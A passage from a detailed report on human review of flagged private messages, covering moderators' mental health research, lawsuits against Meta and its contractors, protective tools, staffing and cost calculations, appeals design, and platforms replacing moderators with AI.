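Five moderators scored above the questionnaire's PTSD cut-off, but the interviewers diagnosed only one with PTSD, so the questionnaire does not show that a quarter of moderators have the disorder. The interviewers did rate the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly more severe on average than those of the comparison group, who worked in customer support, though still mild. Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but this ratio comes from three moderators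 and no one in the comparison group. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in depression. Customer support is also stressful, which may have made differences between the groups harder to detect.

The same researchers sent questionnaires to 166 moderators in other countries, mainly India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48% above the cut-off for depression. On average, they had 13 unwanted memories of the material in two weeks. The researchers didn't interview these moderators or compare them with another group. They also didn't test either group of moderators before they started the job, so some may already have been ill.

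Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company, an unusually high response rate for such a survey. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third scored in a range associated with clinical depression. Again, the survey had no comparison group. More than half of the moderators had moved from customer support, and half of those said the move had improved their wellbeing.

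The most favourable results come from researchers who all work for the moderators' employer, the outsourcing company TaskUs. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators through a resilience programme. Secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, which counts as low. Burnout rose slightly. But only 131 people remained at the last measurement, and they had begun with slightly lower stress than the group as a whole. Some of the others may have left because of the work, while others had not been there long enough to reach the last measurement.

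TaskUs also tests applicants before it hires them. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* found that one such test predicted burnout and secondary traumatic stress among moderators. A company that hires resilient people will report better average mental health even if its working conditions are no better. Surveys can also exaggerate the problem, because people hurt by the job may be more willing to answer questions about mental health.

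*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator whom doctors at a Barcelona hospital treated for PTSD. The case shows that the work can precede serious illness, but not how often it does. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies, and they did not all measure the same things.

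Together, the studies make it likely that many moderators are in distress and that a smaller number have a diagnosable illness. They don't show how much of this the material causes, and they give no separate results for people who review private messages.

### The American settlement and the Kenyan cases

In 2018 a former moderator sued Facebook in California for failing to protect her and others from psychological injury. In 2020 Facebook agreed to a $52 million settlement covering more than 10,000 people who had worked for its contractors in four American states. It gave each at least $1,000, and more to those with a diagnosis. Facebook also promised to change its tools, such as by muting videos by default. The case ended without a ruling on whether Facebook was liable or whether the work had made anyone ill. A Spanish court did rule that a moderator's mental illness was work-related, according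 to Spence and DeMarco.

Two lawsuits by Facebook content moderators in Kenya are still open. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated content in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, sued Meta and Sama in 2022. About 185 colleagues filed a second case the next year. Their accusations include human trafficking, unfair dismissal, union-busting and harm to their mental health. They describe spending hours watching videos of children being molested and women being killed, with too little access to counsellors, and are seeking $1.6 billion (Associated Press, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). Sama says it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained support on site.

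Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya, because it had no activities there and did not employ the moderators directly. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal disagreed. But it rejected an order that would have suspended the dismissals and kept the moderators on salary during the case, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*.

A judge was due to rule in both cases in February 2026 but postponed the rulings, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). The court has also ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, a procedural step that allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presents as a victory. The larger group's case was before the labour court again on 19 October, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta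 labour dispute to court* (2026). The allegations remain unproven. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings. In November a human rights group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing companies, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* (2026).

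Hiring a contractor doesn't reliably keep a messaging service out of court, so the service should write the protections for reviewers into the contract and check that the contractor provides them. Counselling should also continue for some time after reviewers leave. One of the Kenyan petitioners told allAfrica that the former moderators had received no mental health care and that most were getting worse.

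### Greyscale and blurring

Meta lets its moderators view pictures in greyscale, which removes colours such as the red of blood, and blur them to hide details. The evidence that either measure protects moderators is weak, and some of it is contradictory.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishnan had professional moderators review unmodified images for two weeks and modified ones for the next two. The 76 who switched to greyscale reported more positive feelings afterwards, while the 37 who switched to blurred images reported fewer and found the blur frustrating. Neither change affected negative feelings. In an experiment by Das and colleagues, people who played the role of moderators felt better if they could adjust the blur with a slider than if they saw the original pictures, but a fixed blur did not have this effect.

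*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) summarises these results and reports two larger tests. In one, the researchers randomly assigned 309 people to see the same 32 pictures in greyscale, blurred or unchanged. In the other, participants chose the format, as Meta's moderators can. The researchers measured mood, anxiety and unwanted memories of the pictures, and found that modifying the images did not reduce the harm. Before the experiments, they had suggested one reason blurring could fail: someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground might imagine a corpse when the person is only asleep.

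*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments which found that moderators judged modified images about as accurately as originals. But moderators in surveys complained that tools that modify images made accurate work harder. The experiments by Lewitzka and colleagues can't settle this, because the first excluded participants who misjudged certain clear cases.

A service can reasonably offer both tools as long as the reviewer can switch them off. Greyscale would be a poor choice for a suspected medical photograph. Google's reviewers looked for redness in the San Francisco father's pictures of his son, and they could not have seen any in greyscale.

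### HateBuffer's softened text

A reviewer has to read an insult to judge it, so blurring doesn't work for text. HateBuffer instead hides the name of the group under attack and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. For example, it changed a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall" to one blaming a hidden group for Korea's "embarrassing moment". In the full version, the reviewer can click to see the original words.

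Park and colleagues tested it with 80 people in South Korea, mostly in their twenties, 11 of whom had worked as moderators for online communities. Each participant judged 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, for an invented news site. The researchers used GPT-4o to write the milder expressions and picked the best by hand. They divided the participants into four groups of 20 and measured their feelings and fatigue before and after the task. The score for feelings runs from −24 (most negative) to 24 (most positive).

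| What the group saw | Feelings before and after | Correct decisions | Hateful comments deleted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.0, then 2.0 | 79% | 62% | 18 minutes |
| Hidden targets | 10.7, then 2.7 | 75% | 54% | 18 minutes |
| Softened expressions | 10.4, then 0.2 | 80% | 67% | 26 minutes |
| Both changes, with originals available | 10.4, then −0.3 | 79% | 71% | 25 minutes |

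Everyone felt worse and more tired after the task, and changing the text made no significant difference to either. People who saw altered comments did rate them as less hateful, at about 3.6 out of 5 instead of 3.9. Three quarters of the group with softened expressions said these had protected their wellbeing. In interviews, participants said they felt distant from the writers' opinions. They may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaires missed, or they may have liked the tool even though it didn't help them.

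Park and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the share of hateful comments that people caught, so the slight increase with HateBuffer that they report in their summary could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that softening the expressions slowed people down. The task took about 44% longer, which means that a reviewer either handles fewer cases or spends longer with the material.

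The experiment lasted an hour, so it can't rule out a benefit that builds up over months. It also used public comments that the researchers chose because they made sense without context. In private messages, the right decision often depends on the exact words and the target. Hiding the target would make "I'll hurt you" and "I'll hurt myself" look the same, and a milder version of the threat that Marta forwarded might not look like a threat at all. A service that uses this method should require reviewers to see the original before they make any decision on a suspected threat or confirm any other flag.

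### Sound, descriptions and duplicates

*Muted sound.* Facebook's settlement included muting, but none of the experiments above tested it separately. Muting seems a sensible default, because a scream can be upsetting even when the picture adds little. But it could make reviews of voice messages and calls less accurate, since tone may show whether a sentence is hostile. The system should offer a transcript first and let the reviewer turn the sound on.

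Showing a short description before the image gives the reviewer a moment to prepare, or to pass the case on. Park and colleagues cite research in which people who had received hostile replies online felt less affected by them if they read a summary first. This is only indirect evidence for images. A description can also influence the reviewer's decision. "This photograph may show an injured child" is better than "suspected child abuse" because it prepares the reviewer without suggesting what to conclude.

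Grouping duplicates reduces the number of times reviewers have to view the same material. If 200 people send the same violent video in a day, one reviewer can judge it and the system can apply that judgement to the other 199 copies. No experiment here measured the effect on reviewers' health. One mistake would affect all 200 people, so a second person should check the judgement before the service applies it widely. A journalist and an abuser can send the same file for different reasons, so reviewers should still read the text around each copy, without opening the file.

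If a service spares its reviewers from viewing a file because employees have already seen another copy, police in the western United States may need a warrant to open the reported file after *United States v. Wilson*. This doesn't matter for most flags, because the service won't report them. For a suspected abuse image, the service has to weigh the reviewer's health against the delay to police.

### Hours, rotation, counselling and the right to refuse

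*Daily limits.* Many employers limit how long people look at disturbing material, but research doesn't yet support a particular number of hours. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between daily hours and symptoms, but most of their participants spent about four hours or less, so the study couldn't show what eight hours would do. Spence and DeMarco found that people who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. They asked about content people found distressing, so someone who was already unwell may have counted more of it.

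Two to four hours a day is therefore a cautious starting limit that hasn't been proven safe. The system should stop sending disturbing cases when the time is up, because a reviewer with a target to meet may keep going. A limit may also improve accuracy if tired reviewers make more mistakes, but these studies didn't measure reviewers' decisions.

Reviewers could rotate between types of content, for example by moving to phishing links for a while after some weeks on abuse images. Gauthier and colleagues recommend longer breaks of this kind but didn't test them. Rotation might make reviewers less accurate at first if they lose practice in a difficult specialism.

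How reviewers spend short breaks also matters. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, pleasant videos reduced negative feelings among people labelling footage of car accidents. In another, by Cook and colleagues, cute pictures raised stress among experienced moderators. Cook and colleagues suspected that people with compassion fatigue react badly to such pictures. A service should let reviewers choose how to spend their breaks.

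*Counselling.* In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but no less general distress. Six in ten respondents said the service made them feel valued or heard, and four in ten thought it had improved their mental health. People who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. The survey can't show whether the worry caused the distress, but the worry is easy to address. Counsellors should work outside the chain of command and tell managers nothing about individual reviewers.

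The TaskUs programme gave people paid time for sessions during their shifts, and 80 to 90% attended. Everyone in the study could take part, so the study can't show what would have happened without the programme. Simple mental tricks also need testing before a service recommends them. In *No evidence of protection* (2026), 202 people did a simulated moderation task, and imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen did not measurably protect them. None of these studies tested whether counselling makes decisions more accurate.

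A reviewer should be able to pass on a case without giving a reason, and doing so should not count against them. Someone who has experienced abuse, or whose own group is the target of an insult, may be unable to bear a case that a colleague can handle. The adjustable blur suggests that control can help, but HateBuffer's option to reveal the original words did not make people feel better. Refusing needn't make decisions less accurate if a colleague with the same training takes over, but an urgent case must reach that colleague at once.

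The right to refuse a case does little to protect a contractor's employee who fears losing their job for using it. The service should check how often reviewers refuse cases. If nobody ever does, that may be a sign that they are afraid to.

Microsoft's *Reviewer training* mentions counselling, workplace support, extra training for specialist teams and wellbeing options in the company's tools. The company doesn't state a daily limit or say whether reviewers may refuse a case.

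### The law for staff who view suspected abuse images

Possessing or copying CSAM is a crime in most countries, and reviewers aren't automatically exempt because of their job. In Britain, even opening a file can count as making a copy.

The American provision that limits providers' liability for reports also protects their employees and agents, unless they act for an unrelated purpose. In return, the provider must let as few employees as possible access the images and must permanently destroy them if the police ask. It would be hard to meet the limit on access with a large team that handles every kind of flag.

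Britain gives people a defence if they can prove they had to make the copy to prevent, detect or investigate a crime. In the EU, exceptions depend on national law. Germany, for example, exempts conduct that serves only to fulfil official or professional duties. If a European company sends its flags to a contractor in Manila or Nairobi, the law there applies to the reviewer too. The company should get legal advice for each country before reviewers receive any images, and give them written instructions that show they are acting for an authorised purpose.

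The instructions should cover at least the following:

- Only members of a small, named team may open suspected abuse images.
- They work only in the company's own review system, and in a room without personal phones.
- They refer to an image by its case number and never email it to a colleague, even to ask for advice.
- They don't search for similar pictures or open other files in the account unless the case requires it.
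- If an image appears unexpectedly in another queue, the reviewer closes it and alerts the team.

The team shouldn't work from home, where a relative could see the screen and the company can't control who has a camera. In the international survey by Gauthier and colleagues, 86% of the moderators worked from home at least part of the time, and 66% reviewed material showing physical or sexual abuse of children. So at least half did both, although they may have reviewed the abuse material only at the office.

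### Reviewers who misuse private messages

A dishonest reviewer could blackmail a user with an intimate picture, sell a celebrity's messages or warn a friend about a report to the police. In 2022, an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of secretly acting for Saudi Arabia. He had looked up the account details of critics of the Saudi government and accepted money and a luxury watch. He was not a content reviewer, but a reviewer may see far more than account details.

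Assigning cases automatically removes much of the opportunity for reviewers to misuse their access, and access logs can reveal some of the remaining misuse. Neither stops a reviewer from photographing the screen. Banning phones in the review room makes this harder, and a faint watermark with the reviewer's ID makes any photograph easier to trace. The service can also add a few invented conversations that look valuable. If details from one appear outside the company, the company can check which reviewers saw it.

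Managers need limits too, because a supervisor may be able to open many more cases than a reviewer can. Opening a large number of conversations at once should require approval from someone in another department. If a reviewer misuses a message, the service should tell the people affected and, where the law requires it, the data protection authority.

These controls can easily make the job worse, because constant monitoring adds pressure to already stressful work. Gauthier and colleagues found more severe depression among moderators who considered their workplace culture poor. The service should tell reviewers exactly what it records and should not use security logs to measure their speed. It also needs a way for them to report the company's own misconduct, which confidentiality rules meant to protect users would otherwise help conceal.

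### Whether automation spares reviewers

Companies that automate moderation often argue that people shouldn't have to look at this material. Neumann and colleagues write that language models could relieve the strain on moderators' mental health. They add that people now mostly review edge cases and appeals, and increasingly label training data for the models. Their paper does not measure whether moderators are better or worse off as a result.

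Automation reduces some exposure. A hash match can block a known abuse image without anyone seeing it again, and Spence and DeMarco's results suggest, though they can't prove, that less frequent exposure would help. But Park and colleagues cite a 2024 report by X in which human moderators handled 99.75% of the more than two million hate posts removed, so automation had spared people very little of that work.

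A better filter may not protect reviewers. In the example service, if a second model cleared most of the false flags, reviewers would receive only 950 flags a day. They would read far fewer harmless private messages, which is good for users' privacy, but they would still see all 450 violations. If harm depends on the number of disturbing messages, the reviewers would be no better off. They might even be worse off, because most of the harmless messages in between would be gone.

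Difficult cases are not always the most disturbing ones. A reviewer may need several minutes to decide whether an insult is a joke between friends and feel nothing afterwards, while software can recognise a well-known execution video with little doubt. Automating cases like the video would help reviewers a great deal. New abuse images and grooming conversations are both difficult and disturbing, and EU law requires a person to confirm them before they are reported. Training a classifier on such material also requires people, often at a contractor, to label examples. According to the Associated Press, Sama stopped moderating content for Meta but continued to label AI data for it.

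To spare reviewers, a service has to let software act alone on some real violations, as well as remove false flags. Blocking a verified match is a good candidate for automation. Reporting one is harder to leave to software, because even hash matches are sometimes wrong. When a reviewer has to check a match, the service could reduce the exposure by first showing a small version of the file, as Apple planned to do, and removing the colour. Checking that a picture belongs on the list usually takes less detail than judging a new one, and the reviewer could still open the full file if in doubt.

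## Adding review and appeal to a running filter, and what it costs

A service that already runs an autonomous filter can keep it on while adding human reviewers in stages, starting where a mistake does the most damage. During the early stages, the service can measure how many flags the filter raises and how many of them are wrong. It needs both numbers to plan the review team for later stages.

### The order of the changes

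1. The service records every decision the filter makes. Users notice nothing, and the work needs only engineers. Without these records, staff who discover a faulty hash can't find the people it affected.

2. Staff check a random sample of recent flags from each class, such as threats, phishing and suspected abuse images. At two minutes each, 400 flags take about 13 hours. If 33 of the 400 turn out to be correct, the precision for that class is probably between 6% and 11%, which is accurate enough to decide that the filter shouldn't suspend anyone by itself. If the service kept no copies of old flagged messages, staff have to sample new ones.

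3. The service stops taking irreversible actions automatically. Reports to the police and permanent bans now wait for a reviewer, while the filter continues to block messages. Suppose 600 of the example service's daily flags are for suspected abuse images. Checking them takes 20 hours a day, or seven reviewers under the formula below. Where the law already requires human confirmation, as the EU does before reports of new abuse images and grooming, this stage has to come first.

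4. The service stops discarding blocked messages and holds them instead, so that it can still deliver a harmless one. Only classes with enough reviewers should get the one-hour deadline suggested earlier. In the other classes, the system would release thousands of messages that nobody had read, phishing links included.

5. The service sends notices and opens appeals, beginning with suspended accounts. If it opened appeals for everything at once and a tenth of the senders of the 5,000 false flags appealed, it would get 500 appeals a day and need 30 people to answer them.

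6. Reviewers take on more classes of flag, in the order that the routing table and the sample suggest. Some classes, such as known viruses, can stay automatic.

Appeals in stage 5 can start with a contact form or an email address, which costs almost nothing to set up, according to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Staff then have to work out which decision each message is about. A link in the notice can avoid this by opening a form that already contains the case number.

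According to TSPA, many more people appeal when it takes a single click, even if they have little chance of success. Extra steps reduce the number of weak appeals, but they also discourage people who doubt that anyone will listen, some of whom have good cases. A free-text field helps the reviewer, but people can also use it to threaten staff or to report something urgent that the appeals team isn't prepared for, such as a child in danger. The team therefore needs a way to pass urgent reports to a safety specialist immediately.

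### What to record about each decision

This is what the record could contain after the filter flags the threat that Marta forwarded to her sister:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 4821-7730 | Connects the notice, the appeal and any correction without using Marta's name |
| Model version | Threat classifier 3.2, threshold 0.80 | Lets staff find every decision by a faulty version |
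| Score | 0.93 | Lets staff compare error rates at different scores |
| Rule | Rule 4, wording of 1 March | Fixes the text that reviewers have to apply |
| Action | Message held, 14 May, 21:40 | Tells staff what to undo |
| Content reference | Pointer to an encrypted copy | Opens the message for the assigned reviewer only |
| Expiry | 14 November, or later if an appeal is open | Sets the date when the system deletes the copy |

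The record doesn't contain the message, so an engineer can study the filter's decisions without reading anyone's chats. For a hash match, instead of a score, the record should name the list and the organisation that supplied the hash. After the expiry date, the service can keep the version, score and outcome for its statistics once it removes the link to Marta. For suspected abuse material, an open appeal can't extend the expiry date indefinitely, because the EU's interim rules allow 12 months at most.

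The wording of the rule matters because rules change. TSPA describes a practice of judging appeals under the current rules, so that reviewers don't have to learn old versions. This is fair to the user if the rule has become more lenient, but if it has become stricter, the user could lose an appeal over a message the rules allowed when it was sent. A service can avoid this by applying whichever version is more lenient, but only if it recorded the old one.

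### From flagged to closed

Each record also has a state. Marta's starts as "flagged" at 21:40 and becomes "held" a second later, when the service stops the message. Two reviewers read the message without knowing she was quoting her husband, and at 22:20 the state changes to "confirmed". The service then suspends her account and sends the notice. Marta appeals the next morning, which changes the state to "appealed". On 16 May a new reviewer accepts her explanation, and the record becomes "released". It becomes "closed" only after the service has restored her account and removed the violation from her history.

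If the first reviewer had dismissed the flag, the record would have moved from held to released to closed. If Marta had never appealed, it would have stayed confirmed until her deadline in November and then closed.

The software should enforce these steps. It should not allow a suspension to be marked as confirmed without a reviewer's number, and it should give every held message a deadline. It should also add a line to the record for each change instead of overwriting the last one, because otherwise a successful appeal would erase the evidence of the original mistake.

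When a reviewer releases a message, the service must also exempt that message from the filter. Otherwise, the filter may flag it again when the sender resends it. Similarly, TSPA warns that a service can repeatedly revoke and restore the same penalty if its moderators and appeal reviewers apply different standards.

### When the filter runs on the phone

An on-device filter uses the same order of stages, but the company can't see the flags. The decision record stays on the phone for a few days.

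The company can't randomly sample flags it never receives, so it has to test each version of the filter on other material. Kath and colleagues describe how language models can write artificial examples of new threats when real ones are scarce. But Kumar (2024), a study they cover, found that such examples often reflected the models' biases and their tendency to avoid writing certain kinds of harmful text. A filter could therefore do well on artificial threats and badly on real ones. Volunteers could let their phones submit some of their flagged messages, except suspected abuse images, but volunteers may not write like other users.

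At the third stage, the phone stops sending automatic reports to the company, and at the fourth it keeps a blocked message in the outbox, where the sender can edit it, delete it or submit it for review. When a corrected version of the filter arrives, the phone can check the outbox again and offer to send anything the new version allows, which fixes some mistakes without showing the messages to anyone.

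In the last stage, the company can review a class of flags only if users choose to share them. If many senders complain about a class, the company can replace the block with a warning that senders can dismiss.

### How many reviewers the example service needs

The number of reviewers depends on the amount of work, the time each person can spend on it and the days they are away:

reviewers = (flags per day × minutes per flag ÷ 60) ÷ viewing hours per day × (7 ÷ 5) ÷ (1 − share of time lost to absence and training)

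The example service, which is invented, has 5,450 flags a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 182 hours. If a reviewer spends five hours a day looking at messages, the service needs a little over 36 people on duty. The service runs seven days a week and its staff work five, which raises the number to 51. Absence and training take up 20% of their time, so the service has to employ 64 reviewers.

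A hundred appeals a day at ten minutes each add almost 17 hours of daily work. With these assumptions, each daily hour of review requires about a third of an employee, so the appeals require six more people.

The formula doesn't guarantee that a reviewer is always on duty. Staffing one position around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week. A person who works five days a week with 20% absence covers four of them, so each position needs six people. If each reviewer worked in only one language, the 64 reviewers could cover ten languages day and night, and a suspected threat in an eleventh might have to wait until morning.

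### What a stricter threshold saves and misses

The service could instead raise the score at which the filter flags a message. Suppose this lowers the share of violations the filter catches from 90% to 70%, and its false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.001%.

| Per day | Present threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 450 | 350 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 150 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 5,000 | 500 |
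| All flags | 5,450 | 850 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 41% |
| First reviewers needed | 64 | 10 |

The stricter threshold needs 54 fewer reviewers but misses 100 more violations a day. For every additional violation that the lower threshold finds, the service holds 45 harmless messages and shows them to a stranger. That isn't worth doing to catch spam, but most people would probably accept it to catch an adult arranging to meet a child. The service should therefore set a separate threshold for each class of flag.

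A second model might avoid this choice. In the earlier example, adding one left 950 flags, which 12 reviewers could check. That saving is close to the one from the stricter threshold, but it depends on the two models making different mistakes.

The price of running that model depends on how much text the service includes in each prompt. Kath and colleagues cite Loukas (2024), in which a system for sorting financial texts put only the most relevant 2.2% of the available examples in its prompts. This saved about $700 on one test set, and the results were at least as good.

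### Viewing limits and second readers

Five hours of viewing a day is longer than the cautious limit of two to four hours for disturbing material, but most of the flags are for harmless messages. Limiting all viewing to four hours a day would require 80 first reviewers, and limiting it to two hours would require 159.

Applying the strict limit only where it is needed costs less. If specialists check the 600 suspected abuse images for no more than two hours a day, the service needs 18 of them, compared with seven at five hours. Another 57 reviewers can handle the remaining flags, bringing the total to 75. The specialists could spend the rest of their viewing time on phishing links, which would reduce the total further.

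A second review adds little work if the first reviewer has already dismissed most of the false flags. Rechecking the 528 confirmed flags takes under 18 hours a day and raises the number of first and second reviewers from 64 to 70. Having two people read all 5,450 flags would double the work, and most of the extra reading would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong.

### Wages and other costs

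Reviewers' pay varies widely between countries and between a company's own staff and its contractors. Ofcom's *annex 5 assumptions on costs and further analysis on costs and benefits* estimates the cost of moderators' time from 2023 median full-time pay in an occupational group that also includes database administrators. A contractor may well pay its reviewers less than this median.

Britain's National Living Wage gives a firmer lower limit. It has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026, or about £24,800 a year for a 37.5-hour week. At that rate, the 64 first reviewers and six appeal reviewers would cost £1.7 million a year, which is about 80p for each flag and £4 for each appeal. Employer's National Insurance would add roughly £3,000 a person. If the service paid twice the minimum, an invented upper figure, wages would be £3.5 million. Work this difficult deserves more than the minimum, and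 a service that pays too little will keep losing the people it has trained.

The stricter threshold would save at least £1.3 million of this, or about £37 for each of the 36,500 additional violations it would miss in a year.

Counsellors, managers and tools cost extra. If each of the 70 reviewers saw a counsellor for an hour every two weeks, the 35 sessions a week would be enough work for about two counsellors. The main cost of the tools is engineers' time on the review screen, the access log and the appeals page. This cost hardly depends on the number of flags, so it is a bigger burden for small services.

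Review also burdens users. If the service holds each flagged message for 20 minutes on average, senders of harmless messages wait a total of almost 1,700 hours a day. Reviewers also open about 1.8 million harmless private messages a year, not counting any they read for context. Budgets don't include this loss of privacy, so a manager who compares thresholds only by price will overlook it.

### Replacing contract reviewers with AI

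Large platforms have been cutting review jobs for several reasons, including AI. Most of these jobs involve public posts, so the cuts indicate how companies think about the cost of reviewers but not how well software would judge private messages.

Meta has disclosed the most. It handed roughly half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta plans to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Financial Times expects this to save billions a year, but Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

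In Meta's early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. This wider coverage would appeal to a service that has to find six reviewers for each language. Meta promises to deploy the systems only once they consistently outperform its current methods, but its announcement gives no sample sizes, so outsiders can't judge how strong the results are.

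One insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless content, and that Meta doesn't have enough oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta trains the models on human reviewers' past decisions. If it employs far fewer reviewers, it will have fewer new decisions to train the models on when slang or scams change, and mistakes in the old decisions will stay in the data.

Covalen, a Meta contractor in Dublin, announced 420 redundancies in November 2025 and later moved 108 of those people to other work. Staff went on strike in January over redundancy pay and collective bargaining, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026). Months later, Covalen put another 720 jobs at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, according to OKdiario's *Meta acelera con la IA y prescinde de cientos que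 la entrenaron*. Annotators checked the output of Meta's models against Meta's rules and tried to get the models to produce forbidden content. One described the job as training the AI to replace its own trainers. Covalen cited changed business conditions and said the decision had nothing to do with performance.

About 400 of these workers were due no redundancy pay because they had worked there for less than two years. The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026) adds that a Meta policy barred them from working on its projects at other contractors for six months. Industry sources called such policies standard. The union replied that much of the available work was on Meta projects.

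The largest of these cuts came in 2025, when Telus, a Canadian company that moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, dismissed 2,062 people. The stated reason was the end of its contract with Meta, not AI. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller one, FIST, sued both companies and asked a court in September 2026 to cancel the dismissals. FIST calls them retaliation because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

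TikTok's explanations are mixed as well. It announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London in August 2025 and about 300 staff in Ireland in July 2026. According to Lo, in *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, the company described the latest cuts as a reorganisation around a few main offices and did not attribute them to AI moderation. It did promise to keep using the latest technology for safety. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, sees the cuts as both a bet on AI and a way of moving some of the work elsewhere.

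Moderators doubt that the software is ready. Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare* relays examples from The Independent in which the software mistook hand gestures for guns and stains on a wall for blood. Users evaded it with combinations of emoji. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British Parliament's science and technology committee, warned that TikTok's cuts to its moderation teams could put users at risk.

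TikTok answers that automated systems make more than 97% of its removals. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that more than 188 million videos were removed in the second quarter of 2026, so the remaining 3% would be about 62,000 videos a day. The 97% figure doesn't measure how many of the automated removals were mistakes, or how many harmful videos the software left up.

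### What a small service can do

A service with 500,000 messages a day, a hundredth of the example service's traffic, would have about 55 flags a day if its filter and users were similar. One person could check them in two hours. But flags also arrive at night and at weekends, and keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock would take six people.

The service can first scan for fewer kinds of content. Matching pictures against verified fingerprints produces few flags, while a classifier for rude messages produces many and protects people from messages they can block themselves. For harassment, the service can rely on reports from recipients.

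If nobody works at night, the service can also have the filter blur a picture or warn about a link until morning instead of suspending anyone. For the rare flag that suggests a child is in danger, an alert can wake a suitably trained employee who is on call. This is practical only if the alert threshold is high enough to keep false alarms rare.

Appeals need a reviewer who didn't make the first decision. In a company with two reviewers, each can hear appeals against the other's decisions, though they may hesitate to overrule a colleague. Several services could share a panel instead. A service of this size would get about one appeal a day, so two people could decide all the appeals from 20 services. The panel would spend ten minutes on a blocked message, while Meta's outside board writes long decisions on famous cases. TSPA considers boards like Meta's impossible to scale up, but that objection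 may not apply to a panel with such short reviews.

The panel members would work inside each service's own system, on the same conditions as the outside reviewers proposed earlier, and would need a contract that covers data protection. They would also have to learn 20 sets of rules, which the services could make easier by adopting the same wording for threats, fraud and nudity. A contractor could also do this job, provided the service pays it the same whether it grants or refuses an appeal.

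TSPA mentions a cheaper option, which is to let users mark a decision as wrong without promising to look at it again. These complaints help a small team find a broken rule or a bad hash, but they can't replace appeals against suspensions because they don't help the person who has lost an account.

### How queues fail

The 64 first reviewers in the calculation can together check about 5,486 flags a day, only 36 more than arrive. If a new scam adds 1,000 flags on a Monday, the backlog lasts four weeks. With 70 first reviewers, the service would clear it in two days. Staff can spot a backlog early from the number of held messages. About 227 flags arrive every hour, so if 1,000 messages are waiting, the average delay is already over four hours. When the deadlines then release messages that nobody has read, staff should at least review the most dangerous classes first and tell users about the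 delay.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag can check 150 in five hours. Setting a target of 300 would, in theory, halve the number of reviewers needed. But a phishing link may take ten seconds to check and a grooming conversation 20 minutes, so reviewers who have to meet a target will avoid the long cases or skim them. The service should plan staffing using a separate average review time for each class of flag, and should not pay bonuses for speed.

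Tired reviewers may rubber-stamp whatever the filter flags. In the example service's queue, they could just as easily dismiss every flag without reading it. A reviewer who did that would be right 92% of the time but would let all 450 violations through. Decisions that take a few seconds and almost always have the same result are a warning sign. A supervisor can check whether a reviewer is reading the messages by mixing in cases with known answers.

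*Mass appeals.* TSPA expects blatant offenders to appeal rarely, because it would waste their time. That may be less true of spammers whose software can fill in the form. A spammer who has lost 10,000 accounts could appeal every loss overnight. A team that handles 100 appeals a day would need more than three months to answer them, and Marta's appeal would be mixed in with them.

The service can group appeals about the same link or batch of accounts, and have a person check a few from each group before deciding the rest together. It shouldn't reject a large group automatically, because a wrong hash also produces hundreds of similar appeals from innocent people. Anyone whose explanation differs from the rest of the group should get an individual review, and appeals over suspended accounts should have a separate queue from those over blocked spam.

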